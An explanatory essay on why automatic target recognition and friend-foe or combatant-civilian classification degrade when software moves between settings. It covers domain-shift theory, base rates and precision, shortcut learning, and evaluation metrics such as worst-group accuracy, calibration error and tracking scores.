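# How a robot's ability to tell friend from foe and combatant from civilian depends on its setting

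## The recognition task and how the setting changes it

Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Engineers have worked on it since the 1970s, and it now runs in missiles, surveillance drones and the guns that defend ships against incoming rockets. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 154 military systems in which software carries out some or all targeting steps. Of these, 49 could attack without a human operator's direct involvement, mostly to stop projectiles that arrive too fast for a person to react.

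How well the software works depends heavily on its setting. A constrained setting is a place or task in which few kinds of object appear and conditions vary little. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened governments and specialists in March 2014 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The ICRC's report on the meeting, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), states that armed forces largely kept such weapons to constrained settings. The weapons mostly had defensive tasks, fired at vehicles and objects rather than people, and operated in simple, static surroundings.

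Outside such settings, clutter gets worse and operating conditions vary more. Clutter is everything in the sensor's view other than the object sought, including look-alikes and things that hide it. Operating conditions are the facts that change how an object appears, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*, sort by whether they belong to the sensor, the target or the environment. There are many such conditions. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, points out that a single vehicle can look different by day and by night, in another season, after rain, or while it is moving or firing.

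### From sensor to decision

Recognition is a chain of steps, each using the output of the one before. It starts with a sensor, such as a video camera, a thermal camera or a radar. Pre-processing then removes noise, steadies the picture and corrects dead pixels. Errors this early are easy to overlook. Ratches gives the example of software that has no rangefinder and may estimate a point's distance by assuming that the ground is flat. On hilly ground the estimate can be badly off, and so can the size the software expects a target to have, so a real truck may look too small to be a truck.

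Detection picks out the patches of the image that may contain a target. If it misses a target, the later steps can't identify it unless it is detected in another frame. A false detection, such as a boulder, is passed to the classifier. If the classifier has categories for five types of vehicle and no option for "none of these", it will label the boulder as a vehicle. Designers of radar systems have long tried to catch such errors early. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, proposed in 1993. It discards obviously empty background in one stage and separates real targets from natural clutter in another before it classifies anything.

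Classification assigns the object to a type, such as "tank", and identification assigns it to a specific model, such as the Soviet-designed T-72. (Usage varies; Ratches calls telling a tank from a truck "recognition" and adds "fingerprinting" for singling out one particular vehicle, such as the car used to plant a bomb.) A wrong classification usually makes the identification wrong too. Software that has classified a truck as a tank, for example, then chooses only among tank models. Even without such mistakes, performance drops markedly from detection to the finer distinctions, according to Ratches.

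Alongside these steps, tracking links detections from one moment to the next so that a label stays with its object. If two men walk behind a van and the tracker swaps them when they come out, a correct label is now attached to the wrong man, and later data may not reveal the mistake. Military writers use the term combat identification for the whole process of establishing what an object is well enough to act on it. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* warns that the evidence is often sparse or late, which makes it uncertain which object a given piece of evidence belongs to.

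In the last step, a person or a program decides what to do, typically given a label and perhaps a confidence score, but little information about how unreliable the earlier steps were. False alarms do harm even if nobody fires. They use up the operator's time, and Ratches reports that ground combat can produce so many that the operator switches the system off. Firing at a false target also gives away the shooter's position.

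Small errors add up along the chain. If five steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). Real errors are not independent, since the same fog can spoil several steps at once, so a system's success rate may be well above 77 per cent in clear weather and well below it in bad weather.

### Allegiance and status

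Even when every step of recognition succeeds, the result is only the type of object, and both sides in a war may drive T-72 tanks. The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018), an American report on defending small army units against drones, states that none of its levels of target acquisition confirms whether a drone is friendly, hostile or neutral. The operator or a commander has to assess that separately, using intelligence and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying.

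Telling friend from foe means determining allegiance, and a friendly craft can help by identifying itself. In identification friend or foe (IFF), one craft sends a coded radio query and a friendly craft returns the correct reply. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a current version that encrypts both the query and the reply. IFF avoids much of the difficulty of recognition because the reply does not depend on what the aircraft looks like. But it can only confirm friends. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or an airliner without the military equipment.

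Telling combatants from civilians is a question of legal status and conduct. The relevant rule of the law of war is distinction: attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Short definitions appear in a 2005 summary of customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice, by Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*:

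- A combatant is a member of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, other than medical and religious personnel.
- A civilian is anyone who is not a member of the armed forces.
- A person *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") has surrendered, is defenceless through wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, or is in enemy hands, and neither commits a hostile act nor tries to escape.

Civilians lose their protection against attack if they take a direct part in hostilities, but only while they do so. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that they remain civilians throughout. The right answer for a machine classifying one person can therefore change within an afternoon, even if the person looks the same. Combatants must distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack, but Henckaerts lists this duty only for wars between states. In a civil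 war, where fighters often live among the population, there may be no uniform for a camera to detect.

A person can be a foe without being a lawful target. It is unlawful to attack an enemy soldier who has his hands up, or an enemy medic who is doing his job. A villager has no transponder or code, so his failure to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal is not evidence of his status. An aircraft that doesn't answer remains unknown, whereas under treaty law that most states have accepted, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

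Ratches wrote in 2011 that judging intent had become one of the hardest tasks for military sensing, because detecting a person was no longer enough and soldiers also had to know whether that person was hostile. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the best vision software could recognise simple actions such as running or waving, but could not tell why a person was running. Software has improved a great deal since then, but some of the difficulty would remain with any software, because the image may not show the fact that determines a person's status.

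### Counting the errors

Three measures describe how often a recognition system is right. The table gives invented results for a test with 100 vehicles, 40 of them tanks.

| | Really a tank | Not a tank |
|---|---|---|
| **Software flags it as a tank** | 36 (correct detections) | 6 (false alarms) |
| **Software does not flag it** | 4 (misses) | 54 (correct rejections) |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system flags, here 36 of 40, or 90 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 6 of 60, or 10 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets, here 36 of 42, or about 86 per cent. A commander about to act on an alert needs to know the precision, which falls as real targets become rarer, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

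Military testers often count false alarms per square degree of view or per square kilometre of ground, as Ratches notes, presumably because a landscape has no fixed number of non-targets to divide by. Such rates cannot be compared with the 10 per cent above. The column headings also assume that somebody knows what each object or person really is. Testers know this for tanks they have placed themselves, but with people someone has to decide who counts as a combatant at that moment, and an error in that judgement affects the score.

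### The same camera in two places

A camera system meant to flag people who pose an armed threat could be installed first on a fenced border strip and then, with the same lens and software, above a market street.

| What changes | Border strip | Market street | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of people | Nobody for hours, then one or two | Hundreds, including traders, children, police and off-duty soldiers | Seeing and judging |
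| Occlusion | Cleared ground, little to hide behind | Stalls, vehicles and other people cover parts of the body | Seeing |
| Movement | One person crossing open ground | People stop, turn, run and cross each other's paths | Seeing and judging |
| Light | Floodlights on a plain background | Glare, deep shade, lamps, reflections | Seeing |
| Viewing angle | Fixed camera, known distances | People at every distance, facing every way | Seeing |
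| Share of real threats | Perhaps substantial among those who cross the fence | Tiny | Judging |
| Time to decide | A minute or more | Perhaps seconds, at close range | Judging |

Better equipment helps with the rows about seeing. A second camera can look behind the stall, and a thermal sensor works in the dark. Equipment helps much less with judging. On the border strip, people did most of the judging before the camera was switched on. An authority closed the ground, fenced it and put up signs, so being there is grounds for suspicion, and the software only has to find a human being. Real sentry guns have worked in much this way. Those that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined could tell that a target was human, but not whether it was a soldier or a civilian. In the market everyone has a reason to be there, so the system can't infer anything from a person's presence, and even a correctly detected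 rifle may belong to a policeman or a shop guard.

Hard cases also occur in the strip, but less often than in the market. A person at the fence may be a farmer, a refugee or a soldier coming over to surrender, and the software is no better at telling them apart there than in the market. Whether the rarity of such cases makes the software good enough for a weapon is legally disputed.

Clutter also differs between the two places. Ratches observes that what confuses a search for vehicles differs from what confuses a search for people. In the market, the targets are certain people and the clutter is mostly other people, who may look no different on camera. The review *Image clutter metrics and target acquisition performance* covers clutter measures that aim to predict how likely a human observer is to find a target in an image, how likely a false alarm is, and how long the search takes. Scores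 based on features such as contrast and target size relate to how easily an observer can see a target, so they do not help determine whether a person is a combatant or a civilian.

### The expert view in the early 2010s

At the ICRC's 2014 meeting, the roboticist Noel Sharkey said that automatic target recognition worked only in low clutter and on military objects, such as tanks in the desert and ships at sea. He said that it was unreliable in medium or high clutter and that armed forces did not use it there. Ratches had written much the same three years earlier. Their agreement carries some weight because Sharkey was arguing for human control over weapons, while Ratches worked for the US Army Research Laboratory and hoped to see the technology succeed.

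The evidence for this view is thinner than its repetition suggests. Boulanin and Verbruggen restated it in 2017, but for the effect of weather and cluttered backgrounds they cited Ratches, who cautioned that his judgement of the technology's reliability was difficult to substantiate without classified literature. Ratches was also unclear about how much clutter the technology could handle. In one passage he says medium clutter produces an unacceptable number of false alarms, and in another he reports useful results in "low to medium clutter". He concedes that these labels were subjective, since nobody had a reliable measure of how difficult a scene was.

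The view also dates from a time when recognition software mostly compared an object's shape or signal with stored templates and either found a match or did not. This works well for a whole tank on bare sand but much less well for one half hidden by a wall, and a rock of roughly the right shape can match a tank's template. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that machine learning, in which software works out the distinguishing features from examples, was still confined to experiments in this field. It has since taken over much of the research. Even so, Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most methods for recognising targets in radar images were not good enough for open, real-world use, and Zhou and colleagues still call deployment in real operations "challenging". Both judgements concern radar images, which are slower and more expensive to collect and label than ordinary photographs, so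 they do not apply directly to cameras.

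## Theory: why accuracy in one setting does not carry over to another

The camera system might mislabel only 2 per cent of the images it takes on the border strip and still mislabel any share of those it takes above the market street. The same holds for any software that learns from examples, because an error rate is defined for a particular setting.

### One rule, two errors

A classifier is a rule that takes an image and returns a label. Its expected error is the share of images it mislabels, averaged over the images that a particular setting produces, so a rule has a separate expected error for each setting. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, write the two errors of a rule h as follows, where f(x) is the true label of image x (1 for a threat, 0 for anything else):

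- ε_S(h) = the average of |h(x) − f_S(x)| over images from the training setting
- ε_T(h) = the average of |h(x) − f_T(x)| over images from the deployment setting

(S and T stand for "source" and "target", the usual names in the field. "Training" and "deployment" avoid confusion with military targets.)

Two programs could give identical labels to every image from the border strip and differ only on images with market stalls, which never occur there. Both would have an error of 2 per cent on the strip, but above the market the first would label every image correctly and the second would label every image wrongly. No test on the strip, however long, could tell them apart. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the general problem impossible for the same reason: the two settings may have no inputs in common.

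A guarantee therefore needs some assumption about how the settings are related. The best-known result of this kind is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for two-class problems:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + sampling term + λ

- ε_S(h) is the error in the training setting.
- ½d measures how different the images are. Take any two rules that the software could have learned and count how often they disagree in each setting. ½d is the largest gap between the two disagreement rates that any such pair produces. Estimating it requires images from both settings but no labels.
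- The sampling term allows for having only a limited number of images from which to estimate d. It shrinks with more images and grows with the complexity of the rules.
- λ is the combined error, over both settings, of the single rule that does best in the two together. If no rule works well in both places, λ is large.

In deployment, h can be wrong only where the best joint rule is wrong or where h disagrees with it. The rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher than in training, where it is at most the sum of the two rules' errors. Adding these terms proves the bound.

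With a training error of 2 per cent, ½d of 30 points, a sampling term of 3 and λ of 5, the deployment error is at most 40 per cent, but it could still be 2 per cent.

For large neural networks, the ceiling is usually too high to be useful. These networks can easily tell strip images from market images, and that alone can push ½d to 100 points. The sampling term is also too large. If the rules have a VC dimension (the bound's measure of complexity) of one million, which is modest for a large network, reducing the term to 10 points would take more than 80 billion images from each setting.

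*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that identical images don't guarantee success either. If the same pickup trucks drive through two valleys but belong to the enemy in only one of them, d is zero but λ is large, because any rule that looks only at the trucks is wrong in one valley or the other. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that, without labelled examples from deployment, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed unless the images are similar and some available rule does well in both settings. They also examined the popular remedy of giving more weight to training images that resemble the new setting. It can greatly improve the result in one task and badly damage it in another, even though the available data look the same in both.

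Later bounds replace λ with a direct measure of how differently the two settings label the same image. Chen and Xia (2026) argue in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this measure is undefined when deployment contains images that never occur in training, because those images have no training labels to compare. Their alternative pairs each training image with similar deployment images and compares their labels. It applies to many more kinds of task, but estimating it requires labelled data from the new setting, which an army rarely has for a town it has not yet entered.

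### Changes in appearance, base rate and meaning

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

In a change of appearance, called covariate shift, new kinds of images become common but the correct label for each image stays the same. Software trained on images of tanks in summer may encounter tanks under snow and camouflage netting. A snow-covered tank is still a tank, so adding pictures of tanks in snow to the training data should help.

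A change of base rate (prior probability shift) alters how common each class is but not how it looks. When the front moves on, the traffic at a checkpoint may change from mostly enemy trucks to almost entirely farmers' trucks.

A change of meaning (concept shift) gives the same image a different label. If an enemy militia changes sides, its pickups and flags look the same as before, but they now belong to friends. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that such shifts can occur where classes are "defined relative to some frame of reference". Friend and foe are such classes, since a T-72 that is friendly to one army is an enemy to the other. Collecting more data from before the change makes matters worse, because its labels are now wrong.

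Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered changes of meaning the hardest of these to handle. They also mentioned cases in which several things change at once, which they thought were rarer and, in 2012, impossible to solve. Moving a camera from the border strip to the market street is such a case, because people look different there, a different share of them are threats, and a rifle means something different.

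Without labels it is hard even to tell which change has happened. If only the base rate has changed, the method of Lipton and colleagues recovers the new one from the share of people that the software flags. For two classes the formula is:

share hostile = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose software has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If it flags 14 per cent of passers-by, then 10 per cent of all passers-by are hostile. In another setting, only 1 per cent are hostile, and clutter has cut recall to 70 per cent and raised the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent. The software now flags 20.5 per cent of people, and an analyst who still trusts the old rates will conclude that about 17 per cent are hostile. The analyst can't find the error from the unlabelled images alone, because different combinations of images and true labels can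 fit them perfectly (Tasche, 2023). Estimating the share of each class therefore requires a further assumption.

### Shortcut learning

Changes of setting do the most damage when the software has learned the wrong cue to begin with. A shortcut is a cue that separates the classes in the training data but is not part of the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show how this happens with a small network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons:

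1. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape separates the two, but so does position, and so does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
2. Training rewards any rule that gives the right answers. Nothing in the data marks shape as the cue that the designers had in mind.
3. The network picks up the cue that is easiest for it, which here is position.
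4. The designers test it on new pictures made in the same way. Position still works, so the score is high.
5. When the stars and moons appear in other places, accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

An ordinary test cannot reveal the problem, because the test pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures. Military data could easily contain such a shortcut too. If drones filmed all the fighters in a training set and street cameras filmed all the civilians, a network could score well by recognising the type of camera.

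Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data of the same kind rarely helps, because many shortcuts rely on real patterns. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of photographs contains more cows on grass, and a network can keep using the grass to identify the cow.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) made an early measurement of how much accuracy falls in a new place. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, they trained a network on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest, then tested it on photographs from other days at the same spots and from nine new spots in the same region. The error was 19 per cent at the familiar spots and 41 per cent at the new ones. The mix of species was similar, so a change of base rate probably does not explain the increase. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the animal, removing most of the background, the error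 still rose from 8 per cent to 20 per cent. This suggests that the background explains only part of the increase. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differed between places.

That network is long outdated, but newer models still have the problem, even though many researchers expected bigger models and more varied data to solve it. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested modern models on photographs of objects in usual combinations, such as a toaster with a microwave, and in unusual ones, such as a toaster with a car. Models from five families scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower on the unusual photographs. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear. More data did not reliably help. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had a gap of 9.5 points, while the similar OpenCLIP, which learned from about 2 billion, had a gap of 11.0.

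The team tested whether photographs of odd combinations of objects are simply harder to read by showing artificial scenes to both people and models. People named the main object correctly 98.3 per cent of the time when it appeared alone and 97.3 per cent when it appeared with objects that never accompany it in the training photographs. The accuracy of one widely used type of model fell from 98 to 67 per cent. Pasting cut-out objects into unrelated scenes during training reduced that drop to 3 or 4 percentage points. The same remedy helped much less on real photographs, where a gap of about 4 points remained. It also works only against cues that somebody has already thought of.

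Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed objects on backgrounds that were less and less related to them. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models they tested, by 9 to 19 points between the most and the least related backgrounds. But on some backgrounds, more often scenes of human activity than scenes of nature, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. Street scenery may therefore mislead software less than forest scenery does, though nobody has tested this with fighters and civilians.

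General-purpose models that answer questions about images have a related weakness. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), altering images to contradict expectations cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 78.3 to 46.7 per cent and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 70.7 to 46.6 per cent, and the errors shifted towards the expected answer. Both models date from 2025, and there have been signs of progress since. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images that defy common sense, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the odd images than on normal ones when the questions were yes-or-no, but 7 points worse when they were multiple-choice. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), the best of 15 models got 37.1 per cent, but scores were low partly because the researchers built the test from questions that an earlier model had got wrong. Further training on artificial examples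 of misleading cues raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, including on kinds of cue that were not in the training examples.

None of these tests used military images. Radar images of vehicles show the same weakness in a stronger form, with a fall from 96.8 per cent on the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on new ones in Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*

### Why rare targets make most alerts false

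Software that recognises people equally well in two places can still be trustworthy in one and not in the other. Precision depends on recall (r), the false-alarm rate (f) and the base rate (b), which is the share of all people met who are hostile:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Situation | Hostile people | Other people | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
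|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on an isolated post | 90 | 10 | 95% | 5% | 85.5 | 0.5 | 99.4% |
| Market street | 10 | 990 | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Market street, with the effect of clutter | 10 | 990 | 70% | 20% | 7 | 198 | 3.4% |

In the first two rows the software mislabels exactly 5 per cent of people, yet almost every alert is right in one place and five out of six are wrong in the other. Even a tight bound on expected error would not show this difference. A program that never flags anyone would be useless, but its expected error in the market would be lower, because it would be wrong about only 1 per cent of the people there.

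The second row assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate carry over unchanged. Lipton and colleagues prove that they do if only the base rate changes, because each class still looks the same and the software's output depends only on the image. The third row is probably closer to a real market, although its figures are invented. Clutter hides some hostile people and adds innocent look-alikes, so precision falls again, by almost four-fifths.

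Even perfect recall would raise precision in the market only from 16.1 to 16.8 per cent if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5 per cent. For nine alerts in ten to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Real base rates can be lower still. Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 operated with a friendly-to-enemy ratio of 4,000 to 1, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

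### When an alert justifies acting

How high precision must be depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a person is a real target, given everything the system has observed. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful engagement (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed one (a false negative). Engaging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Engaging is the cheaper choice when

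(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

which rearranges to

p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

The threshold is 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99 per cent if killing a bystander is 99 times as bad as letting an attacker go. An alert at the isolated post, where precision is 99.4 per cent, meets even the stricter threshold. Precision in the market is only 16 per cent, so an alert there would meet the threshold only if killing a bystander were less than a fifth as bad as letting an attacker go.

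The rule simplifies the real decision in at least two ways. It leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often the best one when time allows. It also treats a civilian's death as a harm to weigh against others, whereas the law requires that a person whose status is in doubt be considered a civilian. Still, it shows that no single level of accuracy is good enough everywhere, since both p and the harms depend on the place.

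### Why a threshold does not transfer

The software gives each person a score, and its designers choose a score above which it raises an alert. Suppose they tune the software at the isolated post, where 90 of 100 people are hostile, and its scores are well calibrated there, so that 99 of every 100 people who score 99 per cent are hostile.

At the post, a score of 99 per cent means the odds that the person is hostile are 99 to 1. The odds were already 9 to 1 before anyone looked at the image, because nine in ten people there are hostile, so the image multiplied them by only 11. In the market, where one person in a hundred is hostile, the odds before looking are 1 to 99. The same image raises them to 11 to 99, or 1 to 9. The person therefore has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile, although the screen still shows 99 per cent.

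In the market, the image would have to multiply the odds by 9,801 instead of 11 to justify 99 per cent confidence. On the scale tuned at the post, that is a score of about 99.999 per cent. Few people would score that high, so a threshold set there would miss most of the attackers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the same effect with two classes that differ in a single measurement. When one class grows from half of all cases to 80 per cent, the best dividing line moves, and a classifier that keeps the old line makes more mistakes than necessary.

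Simple arithmetic can correct the scores if someone knows the new base rate and the people in each class look the same as before. Neither condition is likely to hold in the market. Clutter changes how strongly an image counts as evidence, so the factor of 11 may be wrong there.

### Errors that better data cannot remove

Better data can reduce mistakes that come from poor training, such as when a network was never trained on images of snow or relies on the type of camera. Other mistakes remain even with better data because a fighter and a civilian can produce the same image.

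Suppose 100 images each show a man walking beside a road with a rifle. Thirty of the men are fighters and 70 are herdsmen guarding their animals, but nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups. Software that labels them all civilians makes 30 errors, and software that labels them all fighters makes 70. On average, no software can make fewer than 30 errors on these images. The framework of Ben-David and colleagues allows for such cases by letting an image's true label be a fraction, here 0.3. In general, if p(x) is the chance that image x shows a fighter, the lowest error rate any rule can reach is the average, over all images, of the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x).

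More training data would still help. It could correct the software's estimate from 95 per cent to 30, which would give a commander good reason to hold fire. But holding fire would let all 30 fighters go. Separating them from the herdsmen requires a different kind of information, such as an hour of video instead of a single frame, an intercepted radio call, or a conversation with the man.

It is difficult to tell how much of a system's error is unavoidable in this way. Even when the best current software fails on an image, the image may not be ambiguous, because later software may find a detail that everyone had overlooked. An image is certain to be ambiguous only when the deciding fact, such as which side a man belongs to, leaves no trace in the sensor data.

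### The size of the loss

The theory gives reasons to expect accuracy to fall in a new place, but it does not predict by how much. Its bounds are only upper limits, and their most important terms depend on labels from that place. The experiments do not give a general figure either, since the losses range from about 5 points for some models on the photographs of Gairola and colleagues to 74 points on Shaya's radar images.

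The steady decline that Bersch and colleagues found is the closest to a predictive rule. But the steepest decline was about twice the shallowest, and the pattern depended on measuring distance by how image classifiers group objects. When the researchers used a database of word meanings instead, the curve had a different shape. Nobody has a comparable scale for how much a border strip differs from a market street. Estimating accuracy in a particular market requires images from that market and someone who knows which of the people in them were fighters.

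## How the loss of performance is measured

If testers have labelled images from both the border strip and the market street, they can score the same software on each set and compare the results. The difference is the generalisation gap, the performance lost between the conditions a system was developed in and new ones. With A for accuracy, there are two common ways to express it:

- absolute drop = A_familiar − A_new
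- relative drop = (A_familiar − A_new) ÷ A_familiar

The choice of measure can change the conclusion, as the wildlife photographs of Beery and colleagues show.

| | Accuracy at familiar spots | Accuracy at new spots | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 81% | 59% | 22 points | 27% | 2.2 times |
| Cropped to the animal | 92% | 80% | 12 points | 13% | 2.5 times |

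Cropping almost halved the drop in points, but errors grew by a larger factor. Neither formula corrects for lucky guesses. If half the vehicles in a test are tanks and accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent, the relative drop is 47 per cent, although the software is now no more accurate than random guessing. A careful tester therefore publishes both raw scores along with the drop.

The same subtraction works for recall and the false-alarm rate, which are usually more informative about a weapon than overall accuracy. Accuracy combines the two, so it can change when the share of hostile people changes, even if neither rate does.

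### What an average hides

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images of vehicles, 900 showing them in the open and 100 showing them among trees and buildings. Program A labels 95 per cent of the open scenes correctly but only 40 per cent of the cluttered ones, so its average is (855 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 89.5 per cent. Program B labels 88 per cent of the open scenes and 80 per cent of the cluttered ones correctly, for a lower average of 87.2 per cent.

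A buyer who looks only at the averages will choose program A, but in a town where nine in ten images are cluttered, program A would score 45.5 per cent and program B 80.8 per cent.

The remedy is to report results separately for each condition. Worst-group accuracy summarizes these results by giving only the lowest, which is 40 per cent for program A and 80 per cent for program B. It suits weapons better than an average does, because an enemy can choose to hide where the software is least accurate.

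Scoring each group of images separately has two drawbacks. Somebody must choose the groups beforehand and label every image, so a weakness that nobody thought of stays hidden in the average. Small groups also give unreliable scores. With 100 cluttered images, a measured score of 40 per cent could reflect a true figure of about 30 to 50 per cent, and the lowest of many noisy scores is likely to be partly due to bad luck.

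### Better in general, or better at coping with change?

A new program may do better in the market simply because it is better everywhere. Effective robustness separates that general improvement from a particular ability to cope with new conditions. Researchers first test many programs in both settings and fit a line that predicts the new-setting score from the familiar one. Then they calculate, for the program of interest:

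effective robustness = A_new − (the A_new that the line predicts from A_familiar)

Suppose that programs that score 80 per cent on the strip typically score 50 per cent in the market, and programs that score 90 per cent on the strip typically score 65. The line then predicts a market score of 62 per cent for a program that scores 88 on the strip. If the program scores 70 in the market, its effective robustness is 8 points. If it scores 62, its effective robustness is zero, even though it beats most older programs in the market.

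The measure is useful only if the line fits well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between accuracy in familiar conditions and accuracy in new ones on several kinds of image, including satellite pictures and wildlife photographs. The pattern held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training, and it was tighter than theory at the time suggested. So a simple line may predict quite well even when the theoretical bounds are too loose to use.

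The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for microscope images of tissue, so testers can't assume a strong correlation for a new kind of change. Even when the correlation is strong, the loss can be large. The ranking of programs largely carries over, but the best program on the strip may still perform too poorly in the market. Each line also applies to only one pair of settings, and an army can't draw it if it has tested only one program or has no labelled images from the town it is about to enter.

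### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Testers sort the software's answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = the sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose half the software's answers in the market have a confidence of 95 per cent and are right 65 per cent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 70 per cent and are right 50 per cent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20, or 25 percentage points. An operator who trusts the confidence figures on the screen will act on many wrong labels. An experimental US Air Force targeting program also had confidence figures far above its accuracy.

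Software with a low calibration error can still be useless. If one person in ten is hostile, a program that assigns everyone a 10 per cent chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish hostile people from others. Calibration error is also an average, so good calibration on many easy images can hide severe overconfidence on a few cluttered ones. Testers therefore need a separate figure for each condition.

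### Errors that appear only in moving scenes

Scores for single images don't reflect tracking mistakes, such as swapping the identities of the two men behind the van. Testers call this an identity switch.

Testers often fold these switches into a combined score called multiple object tracking accuracy:

tracking accuracy = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) ÷ (number of true appearances)

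An appearance is one person in one frame, so 100 frames that each show two men contain 200 appearances. If the tracker finds both men in every frame but swaps their identities halfway through, that counts as two switches, one per man, and the score is 1 − 2/200, or 99 per cent. But if one of the men was a fighter, the label "fighter" is on the wrong man for half the video.

A different measure, IDF1, matches each computed track to one real person for the whole video and then counts how many appearances have the right identity. This tracker scores 50 per cent on IDF1. Crowds create more opportunities for identity switches, so the first score alone can miss much of the performance lost in a crowded scene.

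### Keeping the test data separate

All these measures require test images that are really new to the software. The usual procedure in machine learning is to shuffle all the images and set aside a random fifth for testing. This fails for video because neighbouring frames are almost identical. One minute of film at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames, and after a random split, about 96 per cent of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The software can then score well by memorising that particular minute.

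*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, used software to group 289 vehicle pictures by their surroundings. The pictures came from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and the groups largely matched the videos. Accuracy also varied widely from one video to another. Because pictures from the same video are so similar, the 289 pictures provide little more evidence about performance in new places than three observations would.

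To measure the generalisation gap, testers need to keep whole blocks of data apart:

- By place: train on some sites and test on others. If there are only a few sites, each can take a turn as the test site.
- By time: train on earlier recordings and test on later ones, so that the season, the vehicles' paint and the enemy's habits have had time to change.
- By sensor: keep every image from one camera or radar out of training, so that the software can't benefit from knowing its quirks.

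A random split estimates how well the software would do on more pictures from the same days and places, while a split by place gives some indication of how it would do in a new town. Separate splits show how much each change reduces performance by itself. In a real deployment, place, time and sensor often change together. To test for that, the training and test data must differ in all three, which leaves less data for training.

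Test data can influence the software even when it is kept separate from the training data. Developers who adjust the alert threshold after looking at results from the test site have in effect trained on it. Large general-purpose models may also have been trained on the test images already, because they learn from huge collections of internet images. Alblas and colleagues did not train their vehicle classifier on the Ukrainian videos, but they acknowledge that the models they used may have been trained on these public videos before. Separating the data also does not show which cue the software relies on, so researchers use other controls, such as hiding the vehicle and testing whether the software can still identify it from the background.

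### One change at a time, or several together

A measured gap in performance is not enough to identify its cause. To find the cause, testers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, for example by photographing the same truck from the same spot at noon and at dusk. Any consistent difference in the score is then due to the light.

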